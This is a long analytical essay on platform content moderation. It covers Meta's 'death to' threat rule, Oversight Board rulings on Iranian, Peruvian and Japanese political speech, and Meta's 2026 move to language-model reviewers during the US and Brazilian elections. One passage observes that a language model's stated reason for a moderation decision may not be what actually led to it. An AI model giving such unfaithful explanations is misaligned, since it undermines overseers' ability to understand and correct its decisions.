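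Their published examples are a better guide. The rewritten tweet about the Mexican government expresses dislike for a government whose members "are all making poor choices". It still names its target and accuses them of ruining the country. But "poor choices" implies that the officials are mistaken, and the author evidently thought they were contemptible. In Srinivasan's terms, the author's anger had presented the government's conduct as a moral wrong, but the rewrite presents it as bad judgment. Another author had cursed the more than 60 million Americans who voted for what the tweet called racist and hateful, and the rewrite changes the curse to strong disagreement.

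Other rewrites kept less of the original. The anti-Muslim tweet had called the Prophet Muhammad a rapist and a murderer. The model changed this to say that people have described him in various ways, some of them controversial, which is true but is not what the author was claiming. By contrast, the rewrite of the tweet about the island still puts gay people, black people and Mexicans there, but uses more respectful names for them. This was in effect Rossini's test of removing the rude words, and the intolerance remained in a polite form that a toxicity classifier is less likely to detect.

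These examples, about five in all, come from a small, old model, and a current one would probably preserve more of the accusation. Its instructions would still conflict, because they call for the same tone but less toxicity, and the tone of an angry post is part of its message. The Supreme Court said much the same about the slogan on Paul Cohen's jacket, and rewriting that slogan as strong disagreement with the draft would have changed what it said.

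Even a clumsy rewrite preserves more than deletion does, and a person complaining about a benefits office might well prefer a mild version of the complaint to none at all. But other readers, including the officials concerned, would think the public was much less angry than it really was, and a government can use information about how angry people are. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that users may find rewriting intrusive or manipulative, which would be understandable if a platform published, under their names, opinions that they had not expressed.

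Much of that objection no longer applies if the author gets to decide. The Perspective plugin for Discourse already showed people a message when they tried to submit a toxic post. A platform could add a suggested rewrite to such a message and let the author accept it, edit it or post the original. It would then again need a threshold to decide what happens to the originals that people choose to post.

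## "Death to Khamenei": Meta's rule on threats and the Iranian protests

Perspective penalises rudeness. A rule against threats is easier to defend because it protects people from violence. But whoever applies it has to decide whether an angry person means the words literally.

In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, deleted a post containing an Iranian protest slogan as a death threat. The details are public because the user who posted it appealed to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations. The Board ruled against Meta in its *Iran protest slogan* decision of 9 January 2023.

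### The cartoon and the penalties

In mid-July 2022, someone posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in a public Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. In the cartoon, his beard formed a fist gripping a blindfolded woman in a hijab, with a chain around her ankles. The Farsi caption directed "marg bar" at the "anti-women Islamic government" and at Khamenei, its "filthy leader". The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranians also chant it to mean "down with". The government was about to hold its National Day of Hijab and Chastity, which opponents of compulsory hijab use to protest.

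Another user reported the post as hate speech the same day. A human moderator classed it as a threat instead, and Meta deleted it. Meta also gave the author's account a strike, which, together with earlier strikes, automatically triggered two penalties. For seven days the author could not post anything new on Facebook except in Messenger. For 30 days they could not post or comment in groups or create new groups. Meta notified them of the first penalty but not the second.

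The author appealed within hours. Meta's software ranks appeals by signals such as the type of content and how widely it is spreading, and closes those that rank too low. It closed this one before anyone read it. Meta told the author that COVID-19 had reduced its capacity for reviews, an explanation the Board called misleading.

Meta looked at the post again only after the Board selected the case. It restored the cartoon in August, after the Day of Hijab had passed, and cancelled the strike, but both penalties had already expired. In September, 22-year-old Jina Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her for wearing an "improper" hijab. Meta was still deleting the slogan as protests spread across Iran.

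### The formula behind the removal

The moderator had followed Meta's instructions. The published rule prohibited threats that could lead to death. Under the internal guidance, "I am going to kill X" broke that rule, but "death to X" generally did not, because Meta reasoned that the word "death" doesn't name a method of violence. However, moderators had to delete any "death to" aimed at a "high-risk person", whatever the rest of the post said. Meta kept the list of high-risk persons confidential, but told the Board that it included current and former heads of state, candidates for that office, people with a history of assassination attempts, activists and journalists.

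The formula gave heads of state more protection from angry speech than ordinary citizens, whereas the European Court of Human Rights gives politicians less. The two positions are partly compatible, since the Court was dealing with insults and accusations and Meta was worried about assassination. The formula also covered activists and journalists, so it protected some of a government's critics. But it left moderators no room to consider context, so it also prohibited slogans that endangered nobody. People could not learn about the exception by reading Meta's rules. And since Meta allowed people to say "down with" anyone, whether a post stayed up could depend on whether a moderator translated a slogan as "death to" or "down with".

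Meta knew that the formula affected protesters. It had suspended it for "death to Khamenei" three times, during protests over fuel prices in 2019, the Iranian election in 2021 and protests over water shortages later that year. It did not do so in 2022. Meta told the Board that public criticism of an exception in an earlier crisis had made it more hesitant. That crisis was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. After Reuters reported that Meta might permit calls for Vladimir Putin's death, the company ruled out such calls against any head of state, according to Bienasz in *Facebook parent Meta clarifies that it won't allow content...*

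Other exceptions made the rule harder to justify. In May 2022, Meta told its internal specialists to delete the Khamenei slogan without issuing a strike. The outsourced moderators who handle most reports could not do this, so a prominent account whose posts went to the specialists could escape the penalties that the cartoon's author received. On 23 September, Meta began allowing the phrase "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother" in Iran. The Board pointed out that this phrase is more directly threatening than "death to Khamenei", which Meta continued to delete.

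### Why the Board called it a slogan

Linguists told the Oversight Board that Iranians commonly use "marg bar Khamenei" to criticise the regime rather than to threaten Khamenei himself. Protesters had chanted it in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021. The rest of the post supported this reading, since it condemned the treatment of women, urged Iranian women not to collaborate in it, and included no plan to hurt anyone. The post also wished death on a government, which only makes sense as a figure of speech.

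The Board assessed the danger using six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document on incitement to hatred: the context, the speaker, the intent, the content, its reach and the likelihood of harm. The post's author was not a public figure and did not appear to want violence, and the Board thought that readers would not have taken the post as a call for it. Khamenei commanded the full coercive force of the state. Meta had itself judged the risk to be low when it restored the post, and the Board thought that this should have been enough to conclude that the post was not a threat.

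The Board also gave weight to repression in Iran, where the government had banned Facebook in 2009, blocked Instagram and WhatsApp in September 2022 and kept tight control of the traditional media. Deleting a post does more damage where people have few other places to speak. This is a good argument against removing posts, but it doesn't make a threat less credible, since people living under a violent dictatorship may have stronger reasons than others to want the ruler dead. The argument works only because the Board had already found, on other grounds, that the slogan was not a call to kill Khamenei.

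The Board did not extend its conclusion to every use of "death to". "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be far more dangerous, because Rushdie is under a fatwa and an attacker had recently tried to kill him. The Board would also want Meta to act quickly against "death to" posts about politicians during an event like the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, when politicians were clearly at risk and the English phrase was less likely to be rhetorical.

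Meta had restored the cartoon under its newsworthiness allowance, which lets it keep a post that breaks a rule if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. The Board considered this the wrong remedy because the post had broken no rule. An allowance doesn't change how moderators apply the rule, so they will keep deleting other posts that use the slogan. Only Meta's internal teams can grant one, and the "narrow" kind they chose covers a single post, excluding even identical copies. Meta granted 68 newsworthiness allowances worldwide, under all its policies, in the year to June 2022, while the Board thought that people had used the Khamenei slogan many thousands of times in a few months.

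A "scaled" allowance lets anyone use a phrase, usually for a limited time. The Board would have preferred a scaled allowance to a narrow one, but it saw Meta's repeated need for allowances as a sign that the rule itself had to change.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many protest posts it removed under the rule. Researchers working for the Board found 400 public Facebook posts and 1,046 public Instagram posts with the hashtag #MetaBlocksIranProtests between July and October 2022, but these counts measure complaints rather than wrongful deletions. Meta only partly answered the Board's question about how accurately it enforced the rule in Farsi.

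### What Meta changed

The Board made seven recommendations. Meta responded to them during 2023 on a page still titled *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*.

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's answer in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the "death to" rule, with examples of high-risk persons and criteria for allowing rhetorical threats against heads of state | Assessing whether this is feasible |
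| Lean towards scaled allowances for protest speech that is unlikely to cause violence | Partly accepted, without settling what data to share |
| Allow "marg bar Khamenei" in the Iranian protests and reverse past penalties | Accepted |
| Take the sensitivity of the topic and the chance of error into account when ranking appeals | Partly accepted, starting with automatic restoration where an error is very likely |
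| Announce each scaled allowance and how long it lasts | Partly accepted, with a yearly total only |
| Explain narrow and scaled allowances to the public | Accepted |
| Explain how software ranks and closes appeals | Assessing feasibility, with no plan to publish the criteria yet |

Meta permitted the slogan from 23 January 2023, two weeks after the decision, and searched for old strikes to reverse. *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*, Meta's account of the effect, updated in February 2025, reports that the Board used CrowdTangle, a research tool Meta then offered, to count posts before and after the change. The Board found about 30% more posts with the phrase on Instagram after the decision, but no statistically significant difference in Facebook groups and pages.

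Meta says it cannot attribute the increase to chance. However, the number of protest posts also depends on events in Iran, and a simple comparison of two periods cannot separate their effect from that of the new rule. Meta also does not report how many posts were restored or how many accounts were freed from penalties, although the Board had said it would use those figures to judge whether Meta had carried out the recommendation. The Board nevertheless lists the restored "down with Khamenei" posts among its achievements in its five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

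The general rule has changed less. In mid-2026, Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy prohibited threats of deadly violence against anyone, but did not mention heads of state or the phrase "death to". The term "high-risk persons" appeared once, in a heading about less severe threats, without a definition. Meta's definition of a threat included expressions of hope and conditional statements, like the one the US Supreme Court protected in *Watts*. The policy tolerated hopes that terrorists and other "violent actors" would die, but it was unclear whether a government that shoots protesters might count as one.

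Under its published policy, Meta removed threats of serious injury against public figures only if they were credible, but removed such threats against anyone else whether or not they were credible. A user who read this might reasonably think that Meta gave people more latitude when they were angry with politicians, and would not learn that the internal guidance gave them less when they used the phrase "death to".

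Meta has been reconsidering that guidance since 2023. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduces the company's latest progress report, published in March. Meta writes in the report's appendix that it is still assessing its approach to "calls for death" but has "not yet made updates". It promises to report next on the recommendation in the first quarter of 2027, four years after the Board's decision.

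Permitting one slogan did not solve the wider problem for Iranian protesters. After new protests in December 2025 and January 2026, Meta deleted two Instagram videos that showed victims of the crackdown, under its rule on graphic violence. According to the Oversight Board's September 2026 decision, *Graphic Videos From Iran*, Meta restored them behind a warning screen after the Board asked about them. One of the users, who identified as a journalist, had accused Meta of obstructing the documentation of international crimes.

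### A hanging in Peru and a hashtag in Japan

In November 2022, as Peruvian politicians discussed suspending President Pedro Castillo, a Facebook user wrote that "we" would hang him and compared this to the execution of Mussolini. The user explained in the post that the hanging was a metaphor for a vote in the legislature and that Castillo had nothing to fear. Meta deleted the post as a threat. The Oversight Board's *Metaphorical statement against the president of Peru* (2023) reports that Meta reversed itself when the Board raised the case. By then, Congress had impeached Castillo, about two weeks after the post.

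Taken alone, "we will hang" him is more threatening than "marg bar", because it states an intention and names a method. Only the surrounding sentences make it harmless. A system that accepted every such disclaimer would be easy to fool, since anyone can call a threat a metaphor, but this disclaimer referred to a real political process. The case had little effect beyond the post itself. The Board issued a summary decision, which sets no precedent, and repeated its earlier recommendations. Meta (2023) admitted the error and said there would be no further updates.

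In January 2024, a Threads user replied to a post about Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida and a funding scandal in his party. The reply called for an explanation in parliament and added hashtags that combined "shi-ne", meaning "die" or "drop dead", with insults about tax evasion and Kishida's glasses. The user had fewer than 1,000 followers, and the reply received no likes and one report. About three weeks later a moderator deleted it, and a second moderator rejected the appeal. Both moderators spoke Japanese and knew the country's politics. In *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* (2024), the Oversight Board found that the phrase was figurative, as it usually is in Japanese, and overturned the removal, though Meta had already restored the reply.

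This time the moderators had gone beyond the rule's wording. Meta's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* (2024) explains that the company deletes calls for the death of high-risk persons only when they contain the phrase "death to", so that people can still use figurative speech about their leaders. "Shi-ne" ("die") is a different phrase, but Meta conceded to the Board that "die" and "death to" are hard to keep apart when their meanings overlap in the original language. Moderators who know the language and the politics can evidently still make mistakes, at least when their instructions cover phrases rather than meaning.

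The Board therefore went further than it had in 2023 and asked that moderators everywhere allow "death to" when the local language and context showed that the speaker was not serious. This would replace the formula, whereas the Iranian exception only exempted one slogan from it. Meta agreed to assess the idea and reported in March 2026 that the work was still in progress.

### The case for a strict rule

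Meta says in its defence that it has little ability to know what a person intends, so it needs "bright-line" rules that moderators can apply to huge numbers of posts. It accepts that these rules will sometimes remove speech that threatens nobody. Its specialists can look at how people respond to a post, how far it has spread and what is happening in the country, but there are too few of them to do this for every report. Meta also fears that publishing its definition of high-risk persons would help people evade the rule. The Board thought that a general definition with examples would reveal little, especially since its Iran decision had already listed the examples with Meta's consent.

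An assassin killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022, and a man set off a pipe bomb at a speech by Kishida in April 2023, wounding two bystanders. The Board's experts saw no clear link between online threats and recent violence against Japanese politicians, but the IPU's survey suggests that hostility can silence politicians even without an attack.

Relaxing the rules may also lead to more threats. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress in the six months before and after Meta loosened its moderation in 2025. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that violent threats rose sharply. Other events in American politics could have contributed, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about simply dropping rules on threats.

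The Board shares some of this caution. It agreed that Meta should generally remove "death to" posts about high-risk people. In the Japanese case, it considered leaving all such decisions to Meta's specialists but rejected the idea because they would miss too many real threats. In May 2025, it ordered Meta to delete a post the company had left up showing a Peruvian human rights defender with her face covered in blood. According to ICNL (2025), a legal nonprofit whose advice the Board cited, the caption accused non-governmental organizations of financial wrongdoing and of instigating violent protests. The Board called the post a veiled threat, although a search for "death to" would presumably have missed it.

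### Telling a slogan from a threat

A system would have to account for how people use a phrase, not just its dictionary meaning, to keep the cartoon of Khamenei and remove the picture from Peru. A keyword filter can't do this. A language-model reviewer may well have learned that "marg bar" can mean "down with", and it can also take into account the rest of the post, such as a demand for a parliamentary hearing or an explanation that a hanging is a metaphor.

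But much of what the Board relied on was not in the posts. It knew that Rushdie was in more danger than Khamenei, that the Japanese user had a tiny audience and that Iranians were about to protest. A platform could give a moderator or a model some of this context, such as an account's reach and previous posts, and current reports from people who know the country. Meta's policy on coded threats already requires a threatening signal in the post and a second signal from the context, such as a report from the target or advice from local experts that the words could lead to imminent violence. Meta could apply a similar test to "death to" when the target is a head of state.

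Preparing a list of harmless slogans for each country would take less work, and the exception for "marg bar Khamenei" works much like that. But somebody has to notice that an exception is needed. Meta did not consider a single assassination sufficient reason for special measures in Japan, so the moderators there had only the general rules.

Even a well-informed system could only estimate the probability of violence. Suppose that one in a million uses of a slogan came from someone planning an attack, and that deleting the post would prevent half of those attacks. Meta would have to delete two million posts to prevent one attack. Some people would accept that many deletions to save a life, while others would not silence a protest movement for it. Better language skills cannot settle this disagreement, but they can show that the odds differ between slogans and that a threat against Rushdie deserves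 a different response from a chant against Khamenei. Besides deleting posts, Meta can refer threats it believes to be genuine to the police.

Automation can also make a bad rule harder to correct. In a later case about a man confronting an Iranian woman in the street, the Oversight Board warned that automated systems are trained on human moderators' decisions, so when moderators wrongly remove figurative speech, the systems are likely to repeat the mistake on a larger scale. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI for enforcement. If such a system learned from decisions made under the old rule, it could keep treating protest slogans as threats even after Meta had rewritten the rule.

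## Meta's move from human reviewers to language models in the 2026 elections

In 2026, Meta began deploying moderation AI that uses large language models, which might leave up protest slogans like "death to Khamenei" or misread them on a larger scale. Brazil and the United States both held elections that year, and in October a president, a protest movement and a Senate candidate all complained that Meta had restricted their accounts.

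### From fewer removals to fewer reviewers

Meta began by promising to remove less. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025), it estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes. It said it would aim its automated systems at illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and would mostly wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Removing fewer posts could produce such a fall without any improvement in judgment, because a system that removes half as many posts makes half as many mistakes if the same share of its removals are wrong.

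At the end of 2025 Meta also started to publish a worldwide measure of precision, the share of its removals that were correct under its own rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also uses a more flattering figure, that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, cites the company's estimate of more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, or more than 570,000 a day in total.

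In the same quarterly report, Meta said that large language models had outperformed both its existing software and its human reviewers in a test of spotting celebrity impersonators, and that it planned to switch to such models over the next few years. Meta (2026) repeated that timetable in March, saying it would deploy the new systems wherever they consistently did better than its current methods, and would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the systems had stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They had also found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

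None of Meta's examples concerned politics. Most of them can be decided by checking a fact, such as whether an account belongs to the celebrity it names, but whether a slogan about a president is a threat can't be decided that way.

Meta then moved faster than its timetable suggested. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. Meta's goal was to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took this to mean that AI would soon make virtually all decisions about posts and ads, but heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), like Wallace, limits the figure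 to certain types of content. Meta had already used AI for years to detect spam and abuse (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). In 2026 it extended AI to work that people had still been doing, which presumably included many of the harder cases.

Meta may have made the switch partly to save money. It should save the company billions a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, though Meta disputes that motive and says the models are better. In May, Meta also announced that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the integrity teams that deal with abuse and manipulation, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

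### How a language model applies a written policy

A language-model reviewer works from a prompt, a text that the platform's software assembles for each post. The prompt contains an instruction to judge the post, the written policy with its definitions and exceptions, the post itself, and any context the platform chooses to add, such as the comment the post replies to. The model processes all of this together and may write out a comparison of the post with each part of the rule before giving a label such as "allowed" or "threat". Ordinary software reads the label and keeps the post, deletes it or passes it to a person. A platform can also ask the model how likely a violation is, but then somebody has to choose a threshold again.

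Suppose a policy prohibits calls to kill or injure people but allows figures of speech, and someone posts, "Somebody should bury this minister. My mother lost her housing benefit and he went skiing." A keyword filter or a toxicity classifier couldn't apply the exception for figures of speech. A language model can apply it by connecting the two sentences and taking into account that people often use "bury" to mean defeating a politician in an election.

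Because the model takes its rule from the prompt, Meta could permit a slogan worldwide by adding one sentence. But a model that follows instructions well will also enforce bad rules, so if the prompt told it to delete every "death to" aimed at a head of state, it would probably delete more Iranian protest posts than inattentive moderators did. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) stresses that the Community Standards stay the same and only their enforcement changes, so any flaws in the rules remain. Where a rule uses a word like "credible" without defining it, the model applies whatever sense of the word it learned in training.

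Models also make a different pattern of mistakes from human moderators. Suppose protesters use ten slogans equally often. Human moderators wrongly remove one in ten posts using each slogan, while a model judges nine slogans correctly every time and always removes the tenth by mistake. Both have a 10% error rate. But the model removes the tenth slogan from the platform entirely, whereas the moderators leave up most posts using each slogan, and a protester who loses a post can see that others have kept theirs. An appeal won't help if the same model decides it with the same instructions. However, such a consistent error is easier to find and correct than thousands of scattered ones, if someone is looking for it.

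*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports regular errors of this kind in five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, based on five million queries. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as evidence of hatred. They flagged too many posts that argued against hate speech or reclaimed a slur, and missed hatred expressed in coded language. Someone who quotes a minister's racist remark to attack it might therefore lose the post, while the remark itself might stay up if the minister phrased it carefully.

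Most of those services are classifiers that don't read a written policy. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including general-purpose language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people and found that the systems often rated the same sentence very differently. A platform that replaces one model with another may therefore change what people can say without changing its policy.

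Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much stronger ones, and hatred of groups differs from anger at officials. Models also don't always err in the same direction. The ones that Herrmann and colleagues prompted to judge memes mostly missed harmful ones.

### No Kings

No Kings is a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. On 17 October 2026 it held thousands of events across the United States to encourage early voting. Its Instagram account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account stayed offline for about 90 minutes, and that the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m.

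Meta gave two explanations. That evening its spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised for an error and said that accounts which post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone said that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. The traffic had looked like a bot's. The second explanation fits the coalition's reply better, because an account can read a lot while posting little, but it contradicts the first.

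On either explanation, the system was triggered by the amount of activity, not by an angry post or, as far as Meta has disclosed, by the content of any post. It still burdened political speech much as a filter for tone would. A movement is most active on the day of its protest, so a filter for unusual activity will make more of its mistakes on that day, when an hour offline does the most harm. The arithmetic in the worked example from the beginning would be the same if "angry" were replaced with "busy".

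Legum places the suspension in a series of errors that affected Trump's critics. In September, for instance, Instagram had disabled the accounts of Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and Meta called that a mistake too. Legum also asked whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted Meta about No Kings. The company did not answer, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But a list of mistakes against one side cannot establish bias without a count of the mistakes against the other, and at more than half a million wrongful removals a day, there would be many of those.

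### A Senate candidate in Florida

Ten days later, on the evening of 27 October, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an account that the Democratic Senate candidate Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters in Florida. The election was a week away, and her campaign was posting from a rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the account was back by early the next morning.

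The trigger here is less clear. Instagram's notice said that the account, or activity on it, did not follow the rules on "account integrity". It didn't specify the activity, so Nixon could not tell whether the problem was a post, the pace of posting or how her staff had set up the account. The notice gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal, nearly six months after the vote. Meta again blamed an error in its systems, according to Wallace.

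The 50501 Movement, a progressive protest group, also drew attention to the suspension of the No Kings account, and Carbonaro's article treats the two suspensions as a sign that neither was a mistake. Two cases in ten days are too few to support that conclusion, but they do suggest that Meta had not found a way to protect campaign accounts after the first suspension.

### Lula's complaint in Brazil

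The Brazilian case was the most serious because it led to court orders during a presidential election. The complaint came from the sitting president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running against Flávio Bolsonaro, so the case doesn't fit the pattern of a platform silencing a government's critics.

Lula's campaign went to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on 10 October. According to Wallace, it accused Meta of favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and AI restrictions, and of limiting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors.

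The trigger is known for one part of the complaint. The Oversight Board (2026) attributes the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to excessive enforcement of Meta's fraud rules, so anger was not the cause. Hostile speech came up only in a complaint about translation. Users had written "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner"), which Meta's automatic tool translated as "future president". The tool removed nothing, but anyone who relied on it saw an insult to a candidate as support for him, which could be worse for a critic than deletion.

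| Date in October 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Lula's campaign complains to the electoral court |
| 14 | Federal prosecutors open an inquiry into account takedowns |
| 15 | The court orders Meta to treat both candidates equally, or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day |
| 19 | The court finds Meta's response insufficient and gives it 24 hours to prove that it restricted neither candidate |
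| 21 | Federal prosecutors file a civil suit against Meta |
| 25 | Lula wins the runoff with 51.8% of valid votes |

Meta sent the court a list of 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This was a real concession from a company that was replacing its reviewers, but it covered only the two campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could have met a two-hour limit for No Kings, whose account was visible again after 90 minutes, and the coalition would still have missed the height of its protest.

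The electoral prosecutor's office told the court that Meta had not fully complied and, in particular, had not explained how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. The office also argued that the errors differed between the candidates, which undermined the explanation that they were technical. But unequal errors can also arise by accident. A fraud filter with no information about politics will make more errors against one campaign if that campaign's ads happen to look more like fraud. Distinguishing bias from accident requires examining what the filter reacted to, and Meta had not provided that information. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. In early November the court had not yet decided on a fine.

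A group of UN experts also raised concerns about equal treatment of political viewpoints, in a statement republished by the Global Institute of Media and Human Rights as *META must protect political expression and guarantee effective remedy during Brazil elections* (2026). Meta's cross-check programme can guarantee important civic accounts a human review before the company acts against them, and the Oversight Board could not see why No Kings was not in it. The Board also thought Meta should have passed the restrictions on Lula's accounts to its internal experts.

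Such measures would help presidents and national movements, but not the person who posted about the housing benefit. A small Brazilian newspaper's experience shows how little attention other users can expect. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that in late April a Meta AI system classified three job listings on the Facebook page of *Gazeta de Vargem Grande* as fraud and suspended the page, which had 45,000 followers. The newspaper's managers said they had checked the listings with the companies. Brazilian journalists in this position describe endless exchanges with a chatbot and no way to reach a person who can help. Meta had said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals when it disables an account.

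The newspaper's case is closer than the three famous ones to what critics of language-model reviewers fear, because a system apparently misjudged the meaning of a text. Nobody has shown publicly that a language model misread an angry post in the No Kings, Florida or Brazilian cases. Meta's explanation for No Kings suggests that the cause was network security software, a kind of automation that platforms used long before 2026. The cases are better evidence about the shortage of people to correct mistakes quickly than about the quality of the new models.

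### Warnings from inside Meta

Meta employees also complained about that shortage to *The Guardian* on 25 November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost a large part of their staff. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that getting help with a highly nuanced case had become much harder, even for users who knew someone at the company.

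The employees also said that the models themselves struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. According to bdnews24.com's summary, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), some added that opaque AI systems can obscure how Meta reached a contentious decision. An investigator can ask a human moderator why they deleted a post about a president. A language model can also give a reason, but that reason may not be what led to its decision.

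These people have inside knowledge of the systems, and their complaints match what happened to the newspaper in Vargem Grande. But they are anonymous, some have seen colleagues lose their jobs to the software they are criticising, and neither summary includes an error rate from them.

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, more than six times the earlier monthly rate. It isn't clear how much of this increase language models caused. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations' accounts* reports that the 2025 figure covers removals and severe restrictions of groups working on gender, health and justice, and that the count for the year before was 81. The numbers were therefore already rising well before Meta's announcement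 in March 2026. They also depend on people reporting their cases, and more people report once a group becomes known for collecting them. Many of the affected accounts offered abortion advice or posted queer content, so the count is a poor guide to what happens to critics of governments in general.

Meta told *The Guardian* that everyone is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are "baseless". That may well be true, but applying the same rules to everyone can still lead Meta to remove more posts from one side than the other.

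### What Meta's accuracy figures leave unknown

Meta's main defence is that, on average in tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more actual violations. If the tests are sound, this is a considerable achievement, because changing the threshold for enforcement can only improve one figure by worsening the other.

However, these figures are relative, and Meta doesn't give the error rate they are relative to. A 13% reduction would leave 8.7 mistakes per 100 decisions if human reviewers get 10 wrong, and 26.1 if they get 30 wrong. Reviewers probably make the most mistakes on jokes, slogans and figures of speech, so a model could be more accurate than they are on political posts and still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

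The total number of mistakes also depends on how many posts are reviewed. Software can review more posts than people can, and at a lower cost. If Meta used the models to review 15% more posts, the total would return to its old level.

The average could also hide an increase in mistakes about political posts. For example, human reviewers might make 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them affecting political criticism, while the models make 870, 100 of them affecting political criticism. Critics would then lose twice as many posts as before, and Meta could still truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes. The average could hide poor results in some languages too. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language without moderating it well. The employees' complaint about languages other than English could therefore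 be correct even if both of Meta's figures are accurate.

Meta judges the models' mistakes by its own rules, comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Under the old rule on "death to", a model that found 10% more posts like the cartoon of Khamenei would have counted as an improvement.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Precision seems to have improved since the previous autumn, particularly on Instagram. The language models may have contributed, although Meta does not publish separate figures for them. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company calculates precision by having people label samples of removed content, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties.

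But the overall figure mostly reflects spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter and on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, the category under which moderators deleted the Iranian slogan. An invented example with volumes in those ranges shows how much this can hide:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Correct | Precision |
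| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 300 million | 276 million | 92% |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 4.8 million | 60% |
| Both | 308 million | 280.8 million | 91.2% |

Here two of every five removals for violence are wrong, yet the total is almost the same as it would be if Meta handled threats as accurately as spam. Meta evidently understands the problem, because it measures precision separately for each type of violation when it estimates false positives. Its headline figures for 2026 don't include that breakdown.

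These figures are also averages over time. Meta disclosed that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for what it called a very brief period, but said its rate of mistakes otherwise remained consistent. A few days of extra mistakes matter little to most users, but they could be a campaign's last days before a vote. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a way to measure how well it protects elections, including figures it could share. By October 2026, Meta had published counts of stored ads and removed accounts, but no measure of how often it wrongly restricts political speech during an election.

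## The US health agency that hid comments by keyword

A keyword filter only checks for listed words, whereas Meta's language models process the whole post. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, used a keyword filter that hid criticism of the animal experiments it funds. The critics could sue NIH because the First Amendment binds a public agency that runs a page on Facebook or Instagram, although it doesn't bind the platforms themselves.

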